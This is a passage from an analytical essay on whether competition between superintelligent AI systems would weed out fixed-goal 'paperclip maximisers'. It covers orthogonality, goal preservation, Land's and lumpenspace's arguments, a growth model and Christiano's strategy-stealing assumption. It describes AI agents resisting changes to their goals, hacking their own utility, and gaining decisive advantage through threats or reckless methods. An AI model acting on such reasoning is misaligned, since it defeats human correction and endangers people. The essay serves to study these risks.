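# Fixed and changing goals in competition between superintelligent AI systems, and whether several such systems would be safer than one

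## What is claimed, and what fixed and changing goals mean

A superintelligence is an AI system that is far better than people at prediction, planning and most other mental work. Much of the writing about the dangers of such a system starts from the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It bears people no ill will, but it turns the planet and everyone on it into paperclips because they contain atoms it can use.

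The story normally has one such system and no rival able to stop it. A variant has two systems with equal computing power, knowledge and planning skill. One has a single fixed goal of making paperclips, while the other's goals change as it learns. Some people expect the paperclip system to lose because it must devote effort to making paperclips and protecting its goal, while its rival can take up whatever pursuits benefit it most. This argument owes much to the philosopher Nick Land. If the argument is correct, competition between several advanced systems should eliminate paperclip maximisers, and people have less to fear than the original story suggests.

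Others find this unconvincing. The paperclip system could copy what its rival does and put off making paperclips until later. The two systems could also make a deal, or one could have such a long head start that it wins before any real contest begins.

In a 2025 exchange on the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter claimed that a competent enough system will almost certainly end up with stable goals, because drift would make the future worse by the standard of its current goals and so it has reason to stop the drift. A user writing as dawnstrata doubted this, replying that flexible goals are "a universal feature of successful thinking organisms" and that natural selection should cause drift at least across very large distances, where the speed of light makes coordination hard. The user added that locking goals in might even be a long-term risk to achieving any of them. Neither gave evidence,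 and they were partly addressing different questions. The commenter was describing what an agent has reason to do about its own goals, whereas natural selection works on populations whether or not anyone in them has a reason to change.

### Final goals and intelligence

An agent's final goals are what it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it wants because they help achieve its final goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) expresses this distinction mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. A utility function *u* assigns every possible final outcome a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For each available strategy, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the strategy leads to it, then adds up the results. It picks a strategy with the highest total. The function *u*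 represents all of the agent's final goals, and the probabilities represent its beliefs about the world. Its instrumental goals follow from the calculation. For example, a paperclip maximiser seeks iron and electricity because strategies that secure them tend to score well.

In these terms, a fixed-goal agent keeps the same *u* while its probabilities and plans change. In a changing-goal agent, *u* itself changes, whether by the agent's choice, by accident or because selection favours some of its successors over others.

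Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a very intelligent system could have a final goal as pointless as making paperclips. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and an agent can use that skill for any end. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis could hold even if there are moral truths, since an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them fully.

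The paperclips stand for a goal completely alien to human ones, according to the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. The example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a system and because they carry little emotional charge. People often imagine instead that the goal comes from a factory owner's careless instruction. That reading leads to a puzzle raised by dawnstrata, which is that if developers can lock an AI system onto paperclips, they should also be able to lock one onto a good goal, provided they know what a good goal looks like. But nobody need have intended the goal. A system may guard whatever goal it ends up with, even if its developers had little control over which goal that was.

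*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against orthogonality. In evolved creatures, intelligence and values develop together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and the paper calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic for this reason. This is only a weak objection to Bostrom's thesis, which concerns which agents are possible and leaves open which of them anyone will build and which will last. It is a better objection to the stronger claim that an agent with a pointless goal is as likely as any other to arise and prosper. The dispute about competition is over something like that stronger claim, so a person can fully accept orthogonality and still expect paperclip maximisers to lose.

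### Why an agent would keep its goal

In the LessWrong exchange, dawnstrata also found it hard to imagine a superintelligence that never asked whether there was a better goal than its own. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) assigns that question to wisdom rather than intelligence. In its account, intelligence means optimising for a given goal, and a system can do this very well without ever asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. But an agent that does ask needs a standard for judging which goal is better, and the standard it has is its current goal.

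The standard argument for goal preservation is that an agent's current goals give it a reason to prevent changes to them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom explained that an agent's future actions depend on the goals it has then. If a paperclip maximiser came to want cakes, it would make cakes instead. It therefore expects the change to lead to fewer paperclips, which gives it an instrumental reason to prevent it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, gives a milder case, in which a chess robot would resist being altered to play checkers too because it would then play less chess. The argument doesn't require the robot to fear change or be attached to itself.

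The argument does depend on how the agent scores the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked this out for an idealised agent that can rewrite itself at will. At each step the agent picks an ordinary action and also picks the utility function that it will use at the next step. Leaving aside the discount that their model applies to later steps, there are two ways to value a run of future states *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on:

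- by the present utility function throughout: *u*₁(*s*₁) + *u*₁(*s*₂) + *u*₁(*s*₃) + …
- by whichever utility function is in force at the time: *u*₁(*s*₁) + *u*₂(*s*₂) + *u*₃(*s*₃) + …

An agent that maximises the upper sum keeps its goal, but one that maximises the lower sum can easily reach the maximum total by adopting a utility function that gives every state the highest score. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means only that the agent keeps its original goal, which could still be a dangerous one, such as maximising the number of paperclips.

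*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar result for an agent that rewrites itself only when doing so brings a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues went further, showing that if an agent scores the future in the right way, every optimal policy in effect leaves its goal unchanged. Some support also comes from Gallow, a philosopher who doubts that agents in general have reason to seek power. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* found that instrumental rationality biases even agents with randomly selected desires towards preserving those desires, though this is much weaker than a guarantee that they will.

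Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires goal preservation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues point out that an agent that abandons its goal tonight will not fail tomorrow to take the means to any goal it has then, so it never breaks this rule. A critic in the online debate about the paper answered with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she does nothing irrational on the second day, when she no longer has the goal. Her mistake is deciding not to press it while she still wants a blue wall, since that choice ensures she will not get one.

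The critic seems right about anyone whose goal is that the wall be blue. The objection is stronger for an agent that only wants to avoid failing at whatever goals it has at the time, and instrumental rationality alone does not determine which kind of agent an AI system will be. In the same debate, Southan claimed only that instrumental rationality by itself is not a good reason to expect AI systems to keep their goals, and allowed that there may be other good reasons.

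The preservation argument also assumes an agent that already has a settled final goal. Participants in the LessWrong discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* disagreed about whether AI systems would come to have one. One expected learning systems to have a spread of values that varies with the situation and evolves as they meet new situations. Another thought that unstable goals tend to become stable, and gave the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and the werewolf want different things and keep undoing each other's work. Each would gain from chaining up the other, and both might prefer to settle on a compromise goal and stick to it. The example suggests that a system able to stabilize its goals would have a reason to do so, but it leaves open how soon real systems will be able to and what they will do before then.

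### Three things called flexibility

The rival in the opening example, whose wants change as it learns, could be any of several quite different things.

Changing plans does not distinguish a system with changing goals from one with fixed goals, because a capable fixed-goal agent changes its plans as much as any other. A paperclip maximiser that gives up mining for trade, or spends a century on physics before making any paperclips, has changed its instrumental goals but kept its final goal. Bostrom limits the preservation argument to final goals for this reason, and expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an agent that never alters its utility function but does whatever science it needs to build the best technology for making paperclips.

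Some changes that look deeper also leave the final goal fixed. Suppose that developers build a system to do what people want and leave it to find out what that is. In an approach that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has championed, the system assigns probabilities to hypotheses about what people want and updates them on evidence. Its conduct might change enormously over the years, but its final goal would still be to do what people want. Only its beliefs about how to satisfy that goal would have changed. This kind of redescription can go too far, however. Everitt and colleagues note that, for an agent that cannot modify itself, any policy is optimal for some utility function, at least the one that assigns the highest utility to following that policy. If such functions counted as final goals, every agent would trivially have a fixed goal. To count as a final goal, a goal has to help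 predict what the agent will do, as the desire for paperclips does.

Another possibility is that the agent deliberately rewrites its final goal, which Bostrom allows for in several situations. Part of a utility function may take more resources to store and process than it is ever likely to be worth, so the agent has reason to delete it. An agent may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. When others can see its goals, it may gain from changing them, for example by coming to value honouring contracts for its own sake, a case that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also mentions. People sometimes go further. Somebody who decides to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake later, without doing so now. In the storage and contract cases the change serves the old goal, so a paperclip maximiser could make the same change whenever it expected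 more paperclips as a result. The more interesting rival is an agent that changes its goals whether or not this serves the old ones, and it is an open question whether that gives it any advantage.

Goals can also change without anyone choosing it. Goal drift is unplanned change in what an agent pursues, over time or from one version to the next. Selection is the process by which agents with some traits survive, grow or get copied more than others. Venkat Arun imagines a population of paperclip-making machines with no central authority to enforce the objective, and expects natural selection to take over. If one machine puts slightly more energy into copying itself and its copies do likewise, its line will tend to outnumber the others. The typical goal in the population could then move a long way even if no machine ever changed its own. By the argument for goal preservation, every machine has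 a motive to prevent this, but it may not be able to.

The dispute is therefore about deliberate rewriting as well as drift and selection, and it matters which of them an optimist has in mind. Agents that revise their own goals would prevail if rewriting decides the competition, whereas selection would favor whatever copies and grows best, which could be a large number of agents that are each quite rigid.

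### How many systems, and what optimism needs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, distinguish a unipolar outcome, in which a single superintelligence shapes the future, from a multipolar one, in which several do so through cooperation or conflict. An outcome is also unipolar if a bloc that acts as one shapes the future. Such a system or bloc is also called a singleton. In a multipolar outcome, no system can overrule the rest. These terms describe control rather than the number of systems, so a unipolar world could contain thousands of AI systems. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) allows that shifts of power within a multipolar world could still produce a singleton.

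Bostrom's examples mostly concern a superintelligence without serious rivals. He warned that the possible presence of others complicates an agent's instrumental reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understood. So the optimists are not contradicting a settled result when they say that competition makes a difference. But to conclude that a contest between two systems would be good for people, they need three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that fixed goals are a handicap, that competition lasts long enough for the handicap to matter, and that the winners are good for people.

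A fixed goal might be a handicap in a long contest and still do a system no harm, because the actual contest could be short. If the paperclip maximiser gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to disempower all its rivals, it no longer matters that one of them would eventually have overtaken it.

Competition could also last a very long time without any handicap. Two paperclip maximisers that want different designs of paperclip might each have defences that the other cannot break. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model of whether one system will defeat the rest compares how long an attack takes to prepare, how long a defence takes, and how far the second system lags behind the first. None of these quantities depends directly on whether a system's goals change.

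The link to human welfare is the weakest one in the argument. Fixed-goal systems could lose a long and fair competition to systems that have no more use for people than the paperclip maximiser had. Arun's machines compete on copying, and a machine can copy well without looking after anybody. Several superintelligences could also fight for a long time, with people as the casualties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, however, think that multipolar outcomes are probably safer, because among many systems some are likely to be aligned, meaning that they have goals under which people fare well and keep a say over their future. This reason doesn't depend on flexible goals, since it could hold even if every system kept its goal for ever.

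The argument also has an awkward consequence for optimists. If systems lose because their goals are fixed, then a system whose fixed final goal is human welfare would lose along with the paperclip maximiser.

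## The argument that a fixed goal is a burden

### Land's claim

Omohundro argued that almost any final goal gives an AI system reason to protect itself, gather resources, use them efficiently and become more capable. Nick Land accepts these instrumental goals, often called the Omohundro drives, but denies that there is any further goal for them to serve. In a passage from his essay *Against Orthogonality* that the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land claims that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He generalises from evolution: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He means that final goals in nature have arisen only through the overgrowth of instrumental ones. The human taste for sugar fits this pattern, since it once helped people's ancestors find energy and people now enjoy sweetness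 for its own sake.

Land thinks the drive to become more intelligent matters most, because better thinking helps an agent pursue everything else. An AI system that keeps improving its own intelligence should therefore outcompete any system that holds back for the sake of some other goal.

Land makes the point by adapting a well-known example in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee that he would then kill people. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Land argues that anyone who refuses trusts something above intelligence and will lose to those who accept. A LessWrong commenter objected that Gandhi could also look for the way of getting smarter that is least likely to disturb his values, or first work out what preserving them would involve.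 But this caution takes time, and an agent that took the pill at once might get ahead.

Land also points out that large brains that think for themselves appeared very late in the history of life. He takes this as a sign that it is hard to keep a powerful mind working for a purpose outside itself. Another commenter suggested that brains place heavy demands on the body, and may not be useful enough to make up for this until a species is social enough for its members to learn from each other. One of Land's admirers compares a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human, and notes that curiosity grows along with intelligence. But the animals all come from the same evolutionary process, so the trend is weak evidence about machines that people train for other purposes.

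Pollack thinks Land may be right about evolution but doesn't think this settles what anyone should want. If nature supplies no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own goals, and he might choose to love his neighbour. An AI system that learned where its desire for paperclips came from could likewise keep wanting them. Land's argument therefore depends on competition to remove the systems that would keep such goals.

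Even then, his argument doesn't show that changing goals is itself an advantage. The system he expects to win always pursues more intelligence, so its goal is fixed. If he is right, one fixed goal beats all the others. An agent whose goals change would gain only if the changes brought it closer to adopting that goal, and once it had adopted the goal, it would do best to keep it.

### The cost of translating a goal

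The fullest recent version of the argument is *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which the user lumpenspace posted on LessWrong in April 2026. Lumpenspace concedes that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that a superintelligence need not be kind to people, but disputes the expectation that a system which reflects on itself and keeps improving will stay tied to a crude goal it picked up in training. Lumpenspace expects competition to favour goals that depend directly on intelligence, on keeping options open and on understanding more of the world.

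The argument begins with the fact that a goal contains concepts. The concept "paperclip" works well in an office, where people roughly agree on which pieces of bent wire it covers. But a system replaces its concepts with better ones as it learns, and after a few revolutions in physics its most accurate description of the world may not include wire at all. It then has to work out which arrangements of matter, in the new description, count as paperclips. For example, it must decide whether something can be a paperclip if it is too small to hold paper, or if paper no longer exists. The system must settle such questions again after each major change in its concepts, which takes time and computing power. According to the argument, a rival that cares directly about intelligence and power avoids this work.

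Lumpenspace adds that keeping the goal remains a burden after the system has translated it. The system must go on treating paperclips as its final goal even after discovering that it wants them only because of an accident of training. It must also reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. Meanwhile, it has to defend itself against competitors that devote all their resources to becoming more capable.

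The usual defence is that a paperclip maximiser can do science and gather computing power for now, without valuing either for its own sake. Lumpenspace accepts this, but thinks it shows only that a system can do these things without having them as final goals. A long competition would also test whether the system's motives stay coherent through reflection, new concepts and unforeseen events.

Lumpenspace uses people as evidence that intelligence reshapes goals. Evolution gave them drives for food, sex and status, but an alien watching a rocket launch or the Large Hadron Collider would struggle to see those drives at work. Lumpenspace concludes that goals become more general as thinking improves. These examples could also show people finding new ways to satisfy the same drives, as when a physicist does research to be admired. That would be a change of plan, which an agent with a fixed goal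 can also make.

The weakest step is the claim that the rival avoids the work of translation. A system that wants more intelligence needs a concept of intelligence, which is at least as hard to define as a paperclip. One commenter on the post noted that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, such as exploring different kinds of mathematics or becoming different kinds of mind. So the rival also has to decide what its goal means as it learns. Both systems also need factories, cables and power stations to grow, so they have to keep track of these things however their understanding of physics changes. A system that can do that can probably still recognise paperclips too.

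If translation really does take a lot of resources, it would burden a system whose goal is human flourishing more than it would burden the paperclip maximiser. Flourishing is a far more complicated idea than a paperclip, and it is closely tied to human ways of describing the world.

### What readers objected

One commenter challenged the link between new concepts and new goals with the example of physics students. Quantum mechanics changes a person's picture of reality about as much as anything can, yet students who take a course in it don't lose their taste in art or their interest in sex. Lumpenspace answered that a university course doesn't make anyone orders of magnitude more intelligent. The commenter replied that in that case the gain in intelligence alters goals, not the change of concepts. The commenter had found a real gap in the translation argument, which depends on new concepts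 causing trouble for goals. Learning quantum mechanics is a large conceptual change that seems to cause hardly any.

Another reader gave a better example for lumpenspace's side. Coming to believe in God, or ceasing to, can change what a person wants. The difference may be that a believer's goals refer to God, whereas few people's goals refer to the structure of matter. A change in concepts is hard to accommodate when it affects something the goal refers to. If so, a desire for paperclips could survive most discoveries in physics with little trouble.

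Another objection concerns the idea that an intelligent system would lose interest in its goal on discovering that the goal arose by accident. The commenter who raised it knew that evolution had produced his values by accident, and he still cared about them. He added that the post's arguments about selection and computing resources give no reason to reject a goal because of its accidental origin. This seems right, and it removes one of the burdens on lumpenspace's list, because knowing where a goal came from is a burden only to an agent that already wants its goals to have a respectable source.

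Several readers complained that the post attacks a view nobody holds. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a strong form of the thesis, that an intelligent agent with a given goal need involve no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. He argues that if an alien credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make lots of them. One commenter took the thesis to be about what a designer with a deep understanding of minds could build in a universe without competitors, and thought it obvious that competition makes some goals more likely than others.

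Lumpenspace replied that many people do understand the thesis more broadly, and cited a poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took it to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. The sample is too small to show how common the confusion is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly complains that people writing about AI risk defend the modest claim that strange goals are possible, then rely on the bolder claim that we can infer almost nothing about a system's goals from its intelligence. But the critics do concede something to Land's side, because they accept that competition favours some goals and leave open only which ones and by how much.

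One reader questioned whether competition favours intelligence, pointing out that ants do extremely well without much of it. The reader added that a world where digital copying is easy might favour huge numbers of simple agents that mutate quickly and take useful tricks from each other. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the environment faster than the ants could adapt.

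Another reader argued that thinking uses energy, so selection should remove any intelligence that isn't worth the energy it uses. Once there are no new sources of energy to discover, the winners might be space probes just clever enough to copy themselves and consume whatever they reach. Such probes would have what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls locust-like values, which means valuing growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Defenders of the post replied that intelligence also finds new energy, that the most thoughtful species on Earth controls most of what there is to control, and that probes with a bad military strategy would lose regardless of their number. Lumpenspace added that intelligence is the capacity to think hard when it is useful, which doesn't require thinking hard all the time.

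These replies are persuasive while there is still a lot to discover, but less so for a mature civilisation that has already made most discoveries, where further thinking might well bring in less energy than it uses. Land's expectation that intelligence itself will be the winning goal therefore depends on discoveries not running out.

Lumpenspace says it would count against the post if increasingly capable models kept their exact training targets through large changes in their concepts, if self-modifying systems protected whatever goals they inherited, or if agents with narrow, rigid goals regularly beat intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments. It would also count against the post if a single system locked in a crude goal before selection had time to act, though lumpenspace thinks even such a system would have to keep getting smarter to stay in control.

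### How much a small burden matters

If keeping a fixed goal does put a system at some disadvantage, a simple model can help show how much difference that would make, although its numbers are only illustrative.

Two agents start with equal resources. The unburdened one doubles its resources *n* times. Over the same period the other grows more slowly by a fraction *c*, so it doubles only (1 − *c*)*n* times. Dividing the second agent's resources by the first's gives

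2^((1 − *c*)*n*) / 2^*n* = 2^(−*cn*)

and the burdened agent's share of the total is 1 / (1 + 2^(*cn*)). The table gives that share for three sizes of burden.

| Growth lost to the burden (*c*) | After 10 doublings | After 50 doublings | After 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| 1% | 48.3% | 41.4% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 3.0% | 0.1% |

A burden of 10% is ruinous in a long contest, but an agent with a burden of 1% still has a third of everything after 100 doublings. One kilogram of matter, doubled 100 times, would have nearly two-thirds of the mass of the Sun. Real competitors would start with far more than a kilogram, so they would run out of nearby matter after fewer doublings, though they could also grow by using matter more efficiently.

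The effect of a fixed goal depends largely on whether the burden grows with the agent. Suppose the burden uses up the same amount in each doubling period, equal to 1% of the agent's starting resources. By the tenth doubling, this is about a thousandth of 1% of what the agent owns. The early losses have a lasting effect, because the agent also loses the growth those resources would have produced, but its resources settle at about 99% of its rival's. Its share of the total stays close to 49.7% for as long as both keep doubling.

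Translating a goal into new concepts looks more like a fixed amount of work than a growing one. A system with a billion copies needs to work out only once what "paperclip" means in its new physics, and can then send the answer to all of them. Even if each major change of concepts used up 1% of everything the system owned, ten such changes would leave it with about 90% of the total. The burden would keep growing only if new concepts kept arriving as fast as the agent grew and each took a lot of resources to deal with. Nothing in lumpenspace's post shows that this would happen.

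The model also assumes that neither agent attacks the other. If a small lead were enough to win a war, even a burden of 0.1% could be fatal. Without such a war, the fixed-goal agent shrinks relative to its rival but doesn't disappear, and with a third of a solar system it could still make a great many paperclips. Competition would therefore eliminate paperclip maximisers only if the burden were heavy and grew with the agent, or if a rival could turn a small lead into a complete victory.

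### Storing and guarding a goal

Besides translating its goal, a fixed-goal agent has to store it and protect it from damage. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that digital systems could do this reliably for a very long time. A computer can keep several copies of the same information, compare them regularly and repair any that differ, whereas animals pass on their traits through imperfect copying, and people forget and change as they age.

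Error correction can make mistakes very rare with only a few extra copies of the data. Suppose that each stored copy of a digit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong when the system checks it, and that errors in different copies are independent. With three copies and a majority vote, the system makes a mistake only if at least two copies are wrong, and the chance of that is about 3 in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100,000 trillion. Each additional pair of copies reduces the chance of error by a factor of hundreds of thousands, while the storage needed grows only in proportion to the number of copies.

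Unlike translation, the storage a goal needs grows with the agent, because every new copy has to carry the goal. But the goal can take up a small share of each copy. If a copy takes up a terabyte and its goal takes up a gigabyte, the goal uses 0.1% of the storage. Even if this slowed growth by 0.1%, an agent that started with half of the total would still have 48% after 100 doublings.

A commenter on the April 2026 post suggested that an engineer could write some narrow goals in a programming language that allows strict checking and then build them permanently into a chip, with money, time and power as the only real obstacles. The commenter thought more ambitious goals might contain hidden contradictions that careful storage would not remove, which would make crude goals the easiest to guard.

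Error correction has limits. A majority vote doesn't help if an attacker alters every copy at once, or if all the copies share the same mistaken idea of what the goal requires. Finnveden and colleagues also limit their claim to institutions that nothing outside them stops, and a hostile superintelligence might stop one. But a rival without a fixed goal also has to protect its hardware and software, so only the additional protection for the goal counts as a burden.

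Letting goals change also has disadvantages. If an agent's copies drift apart in what they want, they may stop cooperating and start competing with each other, and the agent must then use resources to settle their disputes. In some conditions this could take more resources than keeping every copy's goal the same, and the agent with changing goals would grow more slowly than one with a fixed goal.

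### Would capable agents hold their goals fixed?

The discussion so far has assumed that a fixed-goal agent can keep its intelligence separate from its goal, and so improve the first without disturbing the second. *Orthogonality is expensive* reports an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that this separation requires extra computation. A system with a fully separate goal has to search for a good plan each time it acts, whereas one that has learned good habits for one kind of goal can act almost immediately and ignore features of the world irrelevant to that goal. Millidge expects real systems to compromise between general ability and habits that suit particular goals, because full generality takes too much computation.

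People sometimes use this argument against the paperclip maximiser, but it counts at least as strongly against a rival that can adopt any goal, because that rival needs general abilities that take more resources to run. A system whose habits all serve paperclips would need fewer resources and would also be less able to adopt another goal. It would struggle if the world changed and its habits stopped working, so which design has the advantage depends on how fast the world changes.

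The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic doubt in opening the LessWrong discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. Many writers assume that an AI system will have a single final goal permanently built in, and that an outer process serving this goal will control all of the system's abilities. People are intelligent without being like this. They can question their goals as they question anything else, and it isn't obvious why a capable AI system could not do the same.

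The best reply is that an agent whose preferences keep changing is easy to exploit. Imagine a system that prefers paperclips on odd days and staples on even days. Every morning, a trader could offer to swap its whole stock for the item it now prefers, for a small fee, and the system would accept every trade until it had nothing left. A system that foresaw this would have reason to settle on one consistent set of preferences. But the exploit only works on preferences that keep reversing. A system that switches permanently from paperclips to staples loses at most the fee for one exchange. The reply also doesn't imply that the system will settle on the goal it started with.

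In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor rejects both Bostrom's view and Land's, and takes a position between them. If intelligence and goals were independent, a graph could show them as two lines at right angles, which is what "orthogonal" means. In Land's view, goals move towards a single point as intelligence rises, which the graph would show as a diagonal. Taylor thinks the truth lies at some angle in between.

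Taylor argues that goals are not independent of intelligence, partly because it takes intelligence to have consistent preferences. Avoiding every trade like the ones that ruined the paperclips-and-staples system is a very hard computing problem, so weak agents cannot fully have the consistent utility functions that theorists assign to them. Goals also depend on what an agent can think about. A rabbit has no preference about how to turn stars into computers, and if it became intelligent enough to form one, it would not find the answer among its present wants. But Taylor also disagrees with Land, pointing out that perfectly consistent agents can still have different utility functions. Intelligence rules out some goals and reshapes others, but many remain possible.

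Taylor also describes how a single mind could stop following its goal. Suppose one component scores possible futures by a simple rule while the components around it become more intelligent. Those components might develop their own aims and learn to work around the simple one, much as people use contraception to work around the drives evolution gave them. A defender of fixed goals can accept all of this and reply that it describes an early stage. The first capable systems may well lose the goals they had in training, become more intelligent, and only then settle on a goal and protect it. That goal would still be fixed and might be just as bad for people. Taylor sees no good reason to doubt that something close to a perfect fixed-goal agent is possible in theory, but she is much less sure that anyone could build one or that one is likely to arise.

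If she is right, goals are most likely to change while systems are still growing quickly, which is probably also when they would compete most fiercely. The competing systems would then all have somewhat unsettled goals, so a contest between a rigid paperclip maximiser and a flexible rival might never take place.

The timing objection from Southan and colleagues, that an agent breaks no rule of rationality by letting a goal go, bears on which agents would give up resources to preserve their goals. Suppose an agent in the growth model can either keep its goal and finish with a third of the resources, or drop it and finish with half. A paperclip maximiser that judges the future by its present goal will keep that goal, for the same reason that Marian should press her button. Half the resources are worthless to it if its future self makes no paperclips. An agent that only wants to succeed at whatever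 goals it has at the time will drop its goal and take the half.

The paperclip maximiser would therefore knowingly accept slower growth, and would fall behind the other agent unless it could find a way of keeping its goal that slowed its growth less. Its most promising option is to do whatever the faster-growing agent does and leave the paperclips until later. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, this would let it gain influence just as quickly.

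## The reply that any agent can copy the winning strategy

### Stealing a strategy

The strategy-stealing assumption is named after a proof in game theory. The proof shows that in certain two-player games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player has no strategy that guarantees a win. If the second player had one, the first player could open with any move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

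Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea to competition with AI systems in 2019. He assumed that for any strategy an unaligned system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to do with it, as with money or computing power.

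Suppose an unaligned system controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the system. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the system, then by symmetry each should end up with the same amount of influence, and people should keep 99% in total.

Christiano asked whether people could keep up with something like a paperclip maximiser, but his argument also applies to whether a paperclip maximiser could keep up with a rival whose goals change. Suppose the two start with equal resources and equal planning skill. The rival buys computing power, improves its own design, builds defences and then spreads to other planets. None of these steps depends on what the rival wants, so the paperclip maximiser can take them too. It behaves like its rival until the competition is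 over, and only then starts making paperclips. The delay doesn't matter if it cares how many paperclips there will ever be and not when they exist.

Christiano's argument is that each agent can use the same method to find a good strategy, without watching the others. A paperclip maximiser would work out what an agent that cared only about power would do in its position, and then do that. One reader objected with a story about two equally quick gunfighters, one of whom plans to copy whatever works for the other. The other shoots first and kills him before he can copy it. But a paperclip maximiser that found its strategy by Christiano's method wouldn't have to wait for its rival to act, so it would be as likely to shoot first.

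If any agent can copy the winning strategy, competition doesn't favour any goal over any other, and agents finish with roughly the shares they started with. A fixed goal would not put a system at a disadvantage, whether that goal is making paperclips or promoting human welfare.

### Eleven ways it could fail

Christiano didn't think the assumption was strictly true. He thought it was close enough that people could act as if it were true and then study the exceptions, of which he listed eleven:

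- Alignment: people may learn to build intelligent systems without learning to give them the right goals. If every intelligent system wanted paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for somebody who also wanted paperclips.
- Drift over generations: later generations want different things, so a person with very specific wishes about the distant future has trouble acting on them.
- Institutions: it may be easier to build effective organisations around aims that are easy to measure.
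- Human fragility: a system with no people to look after can threaten to release a plague.
- Manipulation: if a system does whatever a certain person wants, a rival can redirect it by changing what that person wants.
- Unequal persuasion: a simple ideology may be easier to spread than a subtle one.
- Threats: a small group might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and a majority that wants the world to survive cannot copy this.
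- Recklessness: an agent that doesn't mind the risk of destroying the world can use productive but dangerous methods.
- Coordination: agents whose goals are easy to write down may find it easier to agree on a compromise.
- Simulations: some of a civilisation's influence may come from what happens in simulated copies of it, where it is unclear which strategies would work.
- Other preferences: people also want things for themselves now, and what they spend on these things they cannot spend on the long-term future.

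In Christiano's example of the last of these, an unaligned system with 1% of resources spends everything on long-term influence while people spend a tenth of their 99%, so the system accounts for about 9% of that spending. He expected this advantage to arise only once, and thought a majority might win some of it back by taxing savers.

Christiano compiled the list because he was concerned that people would lose, so most of its entries describe advantages for a system like the paperclip maximiser. Paperclips are easy to count and describe, and making more of them does not require anyone to stay alive. When the assumption fails in these ways, simple goals usually do better, whether or not they are fixed. This is a problem for anybody who expects competition to remove crude goals and leave sophisticated ones.

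Of the ways strategy stealing can fail, drift over generations comes closest to favouring changing goals. Christiano considered it the most important of them historically. A sixteenth-century noble with precise wishes for the distant future could do little to bring them about, whereas one who was happy to let later generations decide only had to help prevent a catastrophe. But the first noble had this difficulty because he would die and other people would take over. Christiano thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, after which handing control to a generation with different values would be optional.

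He also noted that a minority cannot copy everything a majority does. If most systems prefer to work with others that share their goals, a lone paperclip maximiser has no natural partners. This disadvantage comes from having a rare goal, and an agent that keeps changing its goals could face it too.

Another reader doubted that people could match an unaligned system while their own AI systems left the long-term planning to them. Christiano replied that if a user expected the resources other agents were gathering to be more useful, the user's AI system would do better, by the user's own judgment, if it copied those agents. The reader answered that this might not be possible. Someone playing chess against a superhuman opponent can see the opponent gaining better positions, but can do nothing about it except hand every decision to a chess program. The paperclip maximiser avoids this problem because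 it does its own planning. A later reviewer concluded from the same list of failures that the assumption was mostly false.

### Which traders survive in a market

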